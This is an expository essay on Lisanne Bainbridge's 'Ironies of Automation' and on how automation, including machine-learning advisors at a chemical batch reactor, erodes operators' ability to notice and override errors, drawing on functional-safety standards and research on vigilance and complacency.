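# Ironies of automation and the loss of the operator's ability to override

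## What is left for a person when a machine does the routine work?

Automation means giving machines work that people would otherwise do. In chemical plants, aircraft, power stations and hospitals, it rarely removes people altogether. An operator stays to watch the machine or approve what it proposes, and steps in when it fails. Operators override the machine when they reject its action or advice and substitute their own decision. Many systems are considered safe largely because an operator can do this.

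The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating routine work leaves operators with the hardest situations and takes away the practice and awareness they need to handle them. The same worry now applies to machine-learning advisors, which learn from data and recommend or flag something but leave the decision to a person. A good advisor is right nearly all the time, and the operator is there for the cases when it is wrong.

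### Three jobs at one reactor

One example is a chemical plant with a batch reactor, a stirred tank that makes its product one load at a time. One ingredient is already in the tank. A second flows in over several hours, and the two give off heat as they react. Cold water in a jacket around the tank carries the heat away. If the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket removes it, the temperature climbs, and it keeps climbing because a hotter mixture reacts faster. Chemical engineers call this a thermal runaway, and it can burst the tank. A runaway can also happen if the mixture is too cold or the stirrer too slow, because the second ingredient then collects in the tank without reacting. The temperature looks normal, or even a little low, until the accumulated ingredient reacts all at once.

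An operator who controls this tank by hand reads the temperature and works the feed and cooling valves. There is no automatic control to override. The operator will make mistakes but can usually see their effects on the tank, and gets a feel for how it responds.

Supervising an automatic controller is a different job from controlling the process by hand. The controller compares the temperature with a target and moves the cooling valve without the operator's input, while the operator watches. To override the controller, the operator usually switches it off and takes direct control of a process that is already running and may be in trouble.

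The operator might also have a machine-learning advisor, trained on the records of several thousand earlier batches, that recommends a feed rate every few minutes. The operator can accept the figure or override it by typing in another. Overriding takes two seconds and no dexterity, but it is hard to know when the recommended rate is wrong.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) describe a person who must approve each output as a gate and a person who supervises a running process as a switch. The process yields no decision without the gate's contribution, but it can run without a switch, who can stop or change the outcome. Baum and Laux place the boundary between levels 5 and 6 of the automation scale by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before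 it acts. Baum and Laux consider this a change in kind, although the scale presents it as one more increase in machine authority.

Suppose the plant replaces the advisor's "accept" button with a message that the new feed rate will take effect in sixty seconds unless someone cancels it. An operator who reads every recommendation loses little, and one who has stopped reading them loses nothing, since they were already accepting wrong figures. Requiring a click to accept helps mainly when the operator is away from the desk, and even then the reactor keeps running at the old feed rate, which may have become wrong. Similarly, Baum and Laux point out that a person who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judging it, is part of the decision process without overseeing it.

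One person can also do both jobs at once. The reactor operator is a gate for the feed recommendations and a switch for the cooling controller. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car whose driver must confirm lane changes and can overrule the choice of route, but cannot correct the emergency braking because it is over too quickly. People can only adjust the braking settings beforehand.

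### Why the machine only advises

A model good enough to recommend feed rates could technically set them too. Engineers keep a person in between for reasons of functional safety, the discipline of showing that protective functions work when needed. One such function in the reactor is the high-temperature trip, a sensor and a valve that cut off the feed above a fixed temperature. Engineers have to show that the trip will work despite random hardware faults and mistakes in its design. For ordinary software, the established way to do this is to write down what the program must do, match each hazard to a measure against it, and test the measures separately.

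Machine learning fits this procedure badly. The fullest account of the difficulty is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A learned model has no specification in the usual sense, because the choice of training data takes its place. In the reactor, nobody wrote the rule "cut the feed when the stirrer slows". The advisor may have learned something like it from the records, but probably not if slow-stirrer batches are rare there. The engineers could add fifty such batches and retrain the model, but the new data may also change how it behaves in situations that have nothing to do with stirrers, so they cannot test the fix on its own.

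Testing is also weaker, because a trained model's structure does not correspond to the structure of the problem the way a conventional program's does. Conditions also drift away from the training data, for example when the plant replaces a sensor with one that reads slightly differently, or when the seasons change. Belliardi (2026), in *Extract from Standards Landscape, Ongoing Activities & Strategy*, adds that engineers in industrial control may be unable to reproduce an incident, and may have to retrain the whole model where they could once patch a single component.

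TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by technology class and usage level. Existing safety standards fully cover Class I. They partly cover Class II, and extra methods can fill the gap. According to the report, there were no known adequate methods for Class III in 2024. Deep-learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III. Usage levels run from A1, where AI can make automated decisions inside a safety-related system, to D, where it has no influence on any safety function. At level C, just above D, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for instance by changing how often the safety system has to act.

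The reactor advisor seems to belong at Level C. It has no part in the high-temperature trip, but bad feed advice would make the trip act more often. This is much better than letting the model run the trip, and TR 5469 mentions redesigning a system to separate its risks from the model's influence as a way to reach Level C. But a Class III model has no accepted route to approval at Level C either. Existing methods suffice regardless of the technology only at Level D, which requires something, such as the report's example of a software sandbox, that reliably keeps the model's behaviour away from the safety function.

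A plant has a strong reason to argue that the model only advises and a person decides, so the operator will stop the model's errors. This argument treats the operator as a safety barrier, which is anything people rely on to keep an error from causing harm. Functional safety doesn't rule this out in principle, since its definitions leave room for non-technical measures. But engineers can test a trip valve on a schedule and estimate how often it will fail. To give the operator comparable credit, they would need the operator's catch rate, the share of the model's errors that the operator detects and overrides.

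TR 5469 allows for a human "supervisor" who approves the system's decisions or intervenes in critical situations, and suggests giving that person a simulator that works out the consequences of different choices. It also warns that human oversight sometimes does not reduce the risk enough and can add new risks. In its example, a driver who does not know that there is black ice on the road cannot see why the automatic system is going so slowly, and takes the wheel. This is a wrongful override, the rejection of correct machine output. The same thing can happen at the reactor when the advisor keeps the feed low for a good reason that the operator cannot see, and the operator, who is behind schedule, raises it.

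A person is also only one of several possible safeguards. The same report describes conventional back-up controllers that take over when a monitor detects trouble, fixed limits on what the model may do, and several models that vote. Sensible designers would cap the feed rate and keep the trip whatever they thought of the plant's operators. These devices don't stop a recommendation that is within every limit but wrong for the particular batch. Unless someone foresaw that case and built a device for it, only the operator can stop it.

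Formal requirements are not yet finished. TR 5469 offers considerations but sets no rules. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. A joint group of AI and functional-safety experts is writing it, according to BSI, the British standards body. In May 2026 Belliardi, secretary of the international committee for industrial process control, listed all three parts as unfinished. Comments on a draft of the examples had closed in April, according to the Serbian standards institute's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Reynolds & Moore, a voting member of the working group, cautioned in its notice for a June webinar, *ISO/IEC TS 22440* (2026), that the content might still change. In October *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), which concerns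 AI predictions meant to help plant operators understand a gas leak, found no finished standard to apply and described TS 22440 as under development.

### What an override takes

An operator can override a machine only if they notice its error, understand the situation, have the skill and time to act, and are willing and authorised to do so.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports another list, by Sterz and colleagues, with four requirements: the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise and reduce the risk, control over oneself (a drunk or exhausted overseer lacks it), and the intention to do the job properly. The two lists agree on most points, but the longer one lists time and practised skill separately. This is useful because automation might erode either of them even when the operator is sober, informed and well-meaning.

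Suppose the reactor's stirrer slows because a coupling has begun to slip. The second ingredient no longer mixes in properly, so the reaction slows and the temperature drops by half a degree. In the advisor's records, a small drop usually meant the batch could take more feed, so it recommends more feed. The recommended amount is within the cap, and the temperature is far from the trip point.

To notice the error, the operator has to see something odd in a half-degree dip and perhaps in the stirrer motor's current, which is shown on another screen. No alarm has sounded. The recommendation looks like the hundreds before it, nearly all of which were correct.

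To understand the two readings, the operator has to connect them, realise that unreacted ingredient is building up, and foresee what it will do when it mixes. Psychologists call this situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the process, what it means and what will happen next. This awareness ought to be at least partly independent of the advisor, or it is a poor check on the advisor. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care doctor who has worked with a warning system for so long that the doctor's own sense of which patients are in danger has come to resemble the system's. The doctor can still overrule an alarm, but the judgement used to do so comes partly from the system. A reactor operator who learned the process mainly from the advisor's recommendations would be in the same position.

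The operator also needs skill. The right response is to stop the feed and keep cooling while someone works out how much unreacted material is in the tank. Getting the stirrer back up to speed comes more naturally, but it may mix everything at once and set off the reaction the operator wants to prevent. An operator who learned the right response in a training course but has never had to use it may still fail to do so at three in the morning.

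Every minute of feed adds to the material waiting to react, so the time available shrinks while the operator thinks. Time can also run short when there is too much output to check. Faas and colleagues asked groups of computer scientists and psychologists to oversee an AI system that had graded student tests. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every test anyway, and found the approach ineffective and frustrating. These were small design workshops that asked people what they needed, so they did not measure how many errors participants caught. They do illustrate a familiar problem, which is that an operator loses the benefit of the machine by redoing all of its work but will miss errors by checking only a sample.

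Last, the operator has to be willing and allowed to act. Stopping the feed may spoil an expensive batch, and may require calling a shift manager who is asleep. The operator would be overruling an advisor that has been right for months because of a suspicion about half a degree, and would have to explain a ruined batch in the morning if the suspicion was wrong.

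## What did Bainbridge argue in 1983?

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how automation can erode what an operator needs to override it. She wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She defined an irony as a combination of circumstances that leads to the opposite of what one would expect. Designers automate a plant to make it depend less on people, but the people who remain may become more important.

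### The hope of removing the operator

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and investigators found that operator errors had helped cause the accident. According to Strauch (2017), managers, designers and regulators then called for removing operators from such systems, reasoning that this would eliminate operator errors.

Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, described the same hope in aviation, the temptation to "automate human error out of the system", and doubted that it would work. One of their examples is a twin-propeller airliner that took off from Los Angeles in 1979. To keep crews from shutting down the wrong engine, it carried a device that detects a loss of engine power on take-off and turns that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the wind. A broken hose set the device off on the right engine, which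 had lost no power. The crew then shut down the left engine, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific, killing people on board.

Wiener and Curry did not oppose automation. They pointed out that crashes into terrain had fallen sharply since 1974, when Congress required airliners to carry a system that warns of approaching ground, even though pilots complained about its false alarms. They thought an airliner without a crew was technically feasible but would remain socially and politically unacceptable for the foreseeable future.

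IEEE Spectrum's *Are we automating ourselves into a corner* traces the ironies back to a 1975 paper by Bibby and colleagues. On her first page, Bainbridge quotes that paper's point that even highly automated systems, such as power networks, need people to supervise, adjust and maintain them. But her argument rests mostly on fading skill and attention, which the quoted passage doesn't mention. Strauch sees a larger debt to Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher who explained operators' errors by the kind of thinking a task demands. Bainbridge later rejected that account of her work. Her paper cites Rasmussen on displays and alarms, but not in the argument about takeover.

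By November 2016, Google Scholar listed 1,800 works citing Bainbridge and 564 citing Wiener and Curry, according to Strauch. He suggests she reached more people partly because she wrote about automated systems in general, while Wiener and Curry wrote about aircraft. *AI and the ironies of automation*, an undated blog post, applies her argument to AI agents. It predicts that experts who only oversee the agents will end up as beginners, but says this is not yet visible because everyone started using them only months ago.

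### The argument in steps

Bainbridge did not number her claims, but they fit together roughly like this:

1. Designers see operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. (Premise)
2. Operators therefore get the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, along with the job of watching the machine and taking over when it fails. (From 1)
3. When an operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong already, so the task is harder than usual. (Premise)
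4. Manual skill fades without use. (Premise)
5. Knowledge of how the process behaves develops through use, and people recall it easily only if they use it often. (Premise)
6. It takes time to build up a picture of what the process is doing now. (Premise)
7. People who have only been watching therefore take over with less skill, knowledge and awareness than a manual operator has, just when they need more. (From 3 to 6)
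8. People cannot watch for rare events for long. (Premise)
9. An alarm therefore has to do the watching, and nobody reliably watches the alarm. (From 8)
10. Where a machine decides because human judgement is not good enough, human judgement is not good enough to check it either. (Premise)
11. Automation therefore gives operators tasks that are possible only for someone who is controlling the process, or for nobody. (From 7, 9 and 10)
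12. The more reliable the machine, the less practice operators get, so the most successful systems may need the most training. (From 4 and 5)

Bainbridge finds two ironies in the designer's low opinion of operators. The first is that designers also make mistakes, which can be a major source of trouble. She gives no figures because, she says, people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers that were hard to interpret. The second is that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks, often without giving much thought to support.

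In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) add an assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly. Under what they call the substitution principle, designers assume that a machine can replace a person in one part of the work without unintended effects on the rest. This generally holds only if the parts don't interact, but in a control room they do, because operators also learn the process and keep track of it by controlling it by hand.

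Bainbridge compares how experienced and inexperienced operators manually move a process to a new level. Experienced operators need few actions, and the process gets there quickly and smoothly. With inexperienced operators, it swings back and forth around the target. She thought that the first skills to fade would be gain and timing, meaning how big a correction to make and when to make it. Suppose an out-of-practice operator sees the reactor's temperature rise and opens the cooling valve. The jacket takes a few minutes to cool, so nothing seems to happen and they open the valve further. The temperature then drops steeply, and climbs again when they close the valve. The operator cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections, and correcting the corrections adds to the work.

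An unusual fault also calls for a new plan, and operators can only come up with one if they know the process well. Bainbridge compared this knowledge to a school subject that someone passed an exam in and has not thought about since. She did not expect classroom teaching to make up for a lack of practice, because people understand and remember little of what they never use. She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run the process by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience. The former manual operators risk deskilling, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A refresher course could not restore the skill in their successors, who would never have had it.

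Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to build awareness of what the process was doing. They used this time to form predictions and decisions they could use later, rather than to memorise readings. For example, they might work out that a batch was running slow and would soon need less cooling. An operator who has to act immediately has only minimal information to act on.

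Bainbridge argued that having operators only watch and call a supervisor would not solve these problems, because the supervisor would be out of practice too and watching is itself difficult. Citing laboratory studies that Mackworth published in 1950, she wrote that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can no longer effectively watch a source where very little happens. She doubted that making operators keep a log would help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

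She also wrote about morale, citing an automated plant she knew of where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She thought that skilled operators feel sure they could take over if they had to. Without that assurance, their job is very boring and very responsible. They also lose status, and may insist on high pay as the last sign of it. Her evidence on morale is thin, consisting of this one anecdote and a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues that found, among other correlations, less stress and better health where operators had more controllable processes. Switching to manual also gave the night-shift operators practice, perhaps unintentionally. Wiener and Curry noticed many pilots regularly switching off the autopilot to stay in practice.

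### Advice from a computer

Nearly all of this concerns machines that act, but Bainbridge also gave one short paragraph to machines that advise, which Strauch leaves out of his summary of her paper. If operators simply carry out a computer's instructions, she wrote, the computer might as well directly control a device more reliable than a person. She added that people following advice react more slowly, and their actions fit together less well, than if they had worked out the sequence themselves, and that they get "no practice in being 'intelligent'".

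An operator at the reactor who realises that unreacted ingredient is building up can plan the whole response. If the steps instead appear on a screen one at a time, the operator has to read each one and find the right control, and cannot prepare for the next. If the second step is wrong, they have no plan of their own to compare it with.

Bainbridge cited no study for either claim. The claim about practice is nearly true by definition for people who accept advice without thinking, but not for those who form their own view before seeing the advice. She also wondered whether very good displays could do similar damage. Memory research suggested that people remember information better if they had to think about its meaning, so operators might learn little from a display that takes no effort to read.

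Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, raised the same worry about the expert systems of the time, which diagnosed a problem and recommended a solution. The user typed in the data and then accepted or overrode the answer. Designers judged such a program by whether its solutions were "usually" correct. Woods wrote that very little was known about how well people can filter out another decision-maker's wrong answers. He expected this filtering to take some expertise, and asked how users would develop or keep it if the program did the diagnosing.

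Woods also thought that users might have the authority to override a machine formally but not in practice. Those who would face serious consequences for a mistaken override may never override, and others may find reasons to reject everything the machine proposes. One of his examples is a program that lays out the wiring of a circuit but leaves the last five wires unconnected. The engineer who has to connect them does not know why the program put the other wires where it did, and must rethink the whole layout. Woods wanted machines to give people evidence to help them decide, instead of a finished solution to accept or reject.

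### Remedies for different kinds of process

Bainbridge's recommendations depend on the process, especially on how fast a failure develops and how much it costs to stop the process. She did not propose a return to manual control.

| Situation | What Bainbridge recommends |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Shut down automatically |
| The process can wait several minutes | The operator can work out what is happening and shut down by hand |
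| Failure takes only seconds | A reliable automatic response; if that is impossible and a failure would cost too much, do not build the plant |
| Failure is slower, but time is short | Operators buy time with thoroughly practised responses, and the machine takes any actions they could not fit in |

Bainbridge was writing about machines when she referred to a "reliable automatic response" to very fast failures. She had just said that even an up-to-date picture of the process would be useless in so short a time. Strauch instead reads the phrase as a reason to train operators until their own reactions become automatic.

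Bainbridge wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously", because a good controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If deposits build up in the reactor's cooling jacket, the controller opens the cooling valve a little further each day and the temperature stays on target. The temperature looks normal until the valve can open no further. She therefore wanted the automatic system to monitor unusual movements as well, which here would mean changes in the valve's position. Wiener and Curry describe an airliner cruising at 36,000 feet over the Atlantic whose autopilot disengaged so gently that the crew did not notice. The aircraft went into a spiral and lost 30,000 feet before they recovered it.

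Bainbridge wrote that if operators have to check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer must use methods and work at a speed that they can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. She rejected adding artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the system.

Bainbridge suggested that operators keep up their manual skill by taking hands-on control for a short period in each shift. If that seemed laughable, she wrote, they should practise on simulators instead. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but fast and accurate reactions need a realistic one. Nobody can simulate unknown faults, so training also has to cover general strategies for solving problems. Written procedures don't cover everything, so operators have to fill in the gaps, and Bainbridge found it ironic to train them to follow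 instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

Bainbridge thought the systems that rarely need intervention might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get less practice than those in a plant where alarms go off all day. Wiener and Curry guessed that moderately reliable equipment could be the most dangerous, because people come to trust it and it still fails. Operators expect very unreliable equipment to fail and become good at handling it, while very reliable equipment seldom needs them. These ideas could both be right, since each failure may become harder to handle as failures become rarer, while the total harm still goes down. Bainbridge's argument doesn't show that automating a plant makes it more dangerous overall.

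### How much of it did she have evidence for?

Bainbridge's claims about manual skill, recall, awareness and attention are all empirical, but she supports them unevenly. On manual skill, she cites studies that compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones. These show the value of skill, but not how much of it an operator loses after a year of watching. She asserts that loss without a citation. For recall she offers the example of a school exam, and for awareness she cites her own earlier research and operators' custom of arriving early for their shifts.

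Bainbridge's source on attention is stronger, but its findings may not apply to control rooms. Wiener and Curry pointed out that research on vigilance dealt mainly with perception, such as noticing a light. A pilot checking the fuel has to combine speed, distance and consumption to see whether the aircraft can reach its destination. Wiener and Curry left open whether this kind of monitoring also gets worse over time. They also listed as unanswered how quickly manual skills fade and whether periodic practice prevents it, but three years later Bainbridge treated the fading as a fact.

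Some of the evidence Bainbridge reported favoured automation. In experiments by Ephrath and Young, people controlled a single loop better by hand, but overall control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot. She concluded that automatic help is most useful when people have a lot to do.

### Is checking the machine an impossible task?

Bainbridge's claim that operators cannot check a better decision-maker rests more on logic than on data. She argued that if people can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than they can and take more into account. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the computer is there because human judgement is inadequate for these decisions, that judgement is a poor guide to which ones are acceptable. She concluded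 that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

In a made-up example, each of 1,000 batches needs either a high or a low feed rate. The advisor chooses wrongly in 10 batches and the operator, working alone, in 50, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on about 59 batches, and the advisor will be right in about 50 of those. An operator who overrides the advisor at every disagreement raises the number of errors from 10 to 50. To reduce errors, the operator needs another way to identify the nine or ten of these batches where the advisor is wrong.

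Bainbridge assumes that judging a decision takes the same abilities as making it, which is often false. A school timetable is hard to construct, but anyone can check that no teacher is in two rooms at once. Similarly, an operator who can't work out the best feed rate for the reactor can still compare the heat the cooling water has carried away with the heat the added ingredient should have released. If too little heat has come out, unreacted ingredient is probably building up, so this check could reveal the slipping stirrer.

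If a check is simple enough to write down, a computer can usually do it too. Bainbridge argues that a computer that can display the correct values to operators should be able to do the monitoring itself. So where checking is easy, a person can do it, but the plant may not need one to. Operators remain useful where nobody has written a check, or where they have information the computer lacks, for instance that a fitter worked on the stirrer that morning. In those cases, an operator who is worse than the computer on average can still be right to overrule it. Woods also mentions cruder clues that the program may be wrong, such as an answer that looks odd for the type of problem, or a situation in which the program usually goes wrong.

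Whether the operator can judge the machine's decisions also depends on why the plant automated. In Hollnagel and Dekker's version of the irony, the machine does the job "more reliably, or cheaper". If it is only cheaper, the operator may be able to judge its decisions, although doing so all day would be tedious and use up the savings. Bainbridge was also writing about checks in real time, and she ends her paper by calling people who work without time pressure impressive problem solvers.

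Only half of Bainbridge's reasoning applies to machine-learning advisors. Nobody has specified their decisions as rules, so an operator could not check whether they were following the rules, even with plenty of time. The operator can only judge whether a recommendation looks acceptable, and Bainbridge thought people had the least basis for that judgement.

### What if the operator can simply stop the process?

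Bainbridge's argument about operators taking over from automation applies mainly to systems that someone must stabilise after a failure, such as an aircraft in flight whose autopilot has failed. Where stopping is safe and cheap, the operator needs neither fine control skills nor a detailed understanding of the process, and Bainbridge would let the machine do the stopping. Her argument about monitoring applies to both kinds of system, because even a process that is easy to stop will be stopped in time only if someone or something notices the problem.

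Many processes fall in between. The reactor operator can stop the feed with one action, but still has to control what is already in the tank.

Ignoring an advisor takes no manual skill, but someone still has to make the decision. The reactor operator might keep the old feed rate for a few minutes while deciding. A doctor who rejects a suggested diagnosis still has to treat the patient, and must work out what is wrong without the machine's help. A decline in manual skill therefore matters much less with an advisor than with an autopilot, but a decline in knowledge matters at least as much.

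## Do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

An operator can override an error only after noticing it. Suppose the reactor's stirrer motor draws slightly too little current for an hour, and the operator misses it. They may have stopped taking in what is on the screen after hours of a dull watch. They may have been doing paperwork and not looked, because the controller has always worked. Or they may have looked at the reading and passed over it, because the last thousand were all fine. Psychologists have studied these as separate problems, and the distinction matters in practice because a shorter watch does little for an operator who never looks.

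### Attention that fades over a watch

Bainbridge took her half-hour limit from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied why British radar operators missed submarines during the Second World War. His volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about one in six of these jumps in the first half hour and more than one in four after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

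The decline is real but smaller than Bainbridge's wording suggests. Mackworth's volunteers were still catching nearly three-quarters of the jumps at the end of the test. But they had a jump to catch every few minutes, while a plant operator may wait months for a serious fault.

Mackworth's volunteers had no machine doing the watching for them, so trust in automation can't be what causes the vigilance decrement. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a 2017 review, treats reliance on a dependable machine as a separate, additional reason operators miss things. Two later studies support this distinction. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (2018) reports that people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) reports that eye movements differ between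 people who have disengaged from a supervisory task and people whose vigilance has dropped.

### Errors that people miss because they are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. People who seldom find anything give up each search sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find.

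Some of these misses were slips of the finger. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer, the effect largely disappeared in their task. Wolfe's group later found that the effect persisted in harder searches even when people could correct themselves.

Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped a set of mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of a screening clinic over several months. Cancer is rare in screening, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same set on its own, so that half the cases were cancers, they missed 12%.

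Because of this effect, operators who conscientiously read every recommendation may still miss a larger share of an advisor's errors as it improves and those errors become rarer.

### The best-known experiment on complacency

Complacency means checking a reliable machine less than its remaining errors warrant. NASA's system for classifying aviation incidents defines it as non-vigilance based on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The word was common in accident reports before anyone had measured the behaviour. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 people in total and provides what it calls the first empirical evidence of complacency's effects on performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report for the US Navy,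 gives more detail on what appears to be the first experiment.

In that experiment, 24 adults did three jobs at once on a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps on and off to keep the fuel in two tanks at the right level. They also supervised an automatic system that monitored four meters showing temperatures and pressures.

Sixteen times every ten minutes, the pointer on one of the meters moved away from its normal position. Usually the automatic system detected this, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the system missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. If they didn't, the pointer went back to normal and they weren't told that they had missed a fault.

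For half the participants, the system detected the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%). For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone did four half-hour sessions, and the experimenters turned the system off for the last 20 minutes.

In the first ten minutes, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many of the automatic system's failures they caught. In every later block, people with the variable system caught significantly more. Their catch rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. Both groups had detected faults about equally well during manual practice, so lack of ability doesn't explain the gap. When the automatic system stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but did not catch up.

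Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and that each uneventful encounter strengthens that view. People are less likely to settle on a fixed view of a machine that keeps changing.

When the meters were the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference. This makes the vigilance decrement an unlikely explanation, since one would most expect it when people watch a single display. People seem to have missed the failures because they were attending to the joystick and the pumps.

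This experiment showed that constant reliability affects checking, but not that checking falls as machines get more reliable. Among people with a constant system, those whose machine missed seven faults in every block did no better than those whose machine missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues found this somewhat surprising. The comparison is weak, because an even split would have put only six people in each of these groups. Even the more reliable machine missed one fault in eight, which would be very poor for a reactor controller.

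### Machines that almost never fail

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, tested more realistic levels of reliability. Their participants also flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring displays for failures, and in part of the research the automation failed only once in three sessions. This time, as reliability rose, people trusted the system more and monitored it worse, and realistic levels of reliability severely impaired their monitoring.

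They also got worse as they gained experience with the system, and did worst on the displays that took the most thought. Wiener and Curry left open the question about monitoring that requires reasoning, but in Bailey and Scerbo's studies, at least, such monitoring was more prone to failure. Connecting a half-degree dip with a low motor current is closer to that kind of monitoring than to watching for a light.

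Foroughi, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Near-Perfect Automation*, had 73 people spend 40 minutes monitoring three search feeds handled by an automatic system. Its only mistakes were one missed target and one false alarm. Only 34% of participants caught the missed target, while 67% caught the false alarm.

The difference makes sense, because a false alarm puts something on the screen to examine, while a missed target leaves the screen looking normal. An earlier experiment with 96 people, *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), also found that participants failed to detect the machine's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. The slipping stirrer sets off no alarm, so it is the kind of error people are worse at catching.

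But the 2019 experiment found little effect of reliability. Each participant watched three displays side by side, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Detection hardly varied between the displays, and eye tracking showed that people divided their attention about equally. Perhaps they did not work out how reliable each display was, or thought of all three as one system. People don't automatically adjust their checking to each machine's record. The evidence that high reliability reduces checking comes mainly from experiments where a whole system was very reliable.

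### Is it a mistake to check less?

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected to how researchers were using the word "complacency". An operator with several things to watch cannot watch them all continuously, and it is sensible to spend less time on the ones that rarely go wrong. Even an operator who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the operator should have looked and show that they looked less often.

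A simple inspection model makes the point. Suppose that looking at the stirrer's motor current costs the operator *c* in time taken from other work, that faults arise at a rate of *r* per hour, and that each fault costs *d* for every hour it goes unnoticed. If the operator looks every *T* hours, a fault waits *T*/2 hours on average, so the total cost per hour is

*c*/*T* + *r* × *d* × *T*/2.

The combined cost of looking and of unnoticed faults is lowest when the operator looks every *T* = √(2*c*/(*rd*)) hours, where *c* is the cost of a look, *r* is the number of faults per hour and *d* is the cost of each hour a fault goes unnoticed. With a cost of 1 per look, one fault in 100 hours and a cost of 200 per unnoticed hour, the operator should look once an hour. If faults become a hundred times rarer, the best interval grows to ten hours, and a fault goes unnoticed for an average of five hours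 instead of half an hour. An operator who followed the formula exactly would seem very complacent to anyone investigating that fault.

In the flight simulator, by contrast, each fault vanished after ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at the meters every ten seconds would catch them all. With two failures in ten minutes, about one such glance in 30 would find something, and with seven failures about one in nine. The experimenters never said how many glances a caught failure was worth. They told participants to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, but also that the automatic system was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed. Someone who gave the first instruction more weight might rarely look at the meters, and it is hard to call that a mistake.

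Another result of the experiment weakens this defence. People with the variable system caught many more failures, yet Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant differences in performance on the other tasks. If the extra checking did not worsen performance on those tasks, people with the constant system could have checked more too. The groups were small, though, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

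A better experiment would tell participants what each task and each missed failure is worth, and give them a fair chance to learn how often the machine fails. The researchers could record where participants look, with an eye tracker or by making them uncover each display, and compare this with the best pattern of looking, calculated from those values and the failure rate. If someone missed a failure while looking at it, that would suggest a lapse in attention or the low-prevalence effect instead of complacency.

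Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, calculated such a benchmark for a flight simulation with one automated task. In their model, the best monitoring strategy was the same however reliable the machine was. The ten-second limit may help explain this. If catching a fault is worth more than 30 glances, the best strategy is to glance every ten seconds, whether the machine misses two faults or seven.

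Bagheri and Jamieson applied the model to earlier data and found that people using constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but became more efficient over time. The researchers considered this inconsistent with complacency, which should get worse as people get used to the machine. By contrast, Bailey and Scerbo's participants got worse with experience.

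Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used another standard. Their participants ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults, and the researchers had worked out which readings they needed to check to confirm each diagnosis. Participants did not check them all, but Moray and Inagaki could still ask whether complete checking was worth the time.

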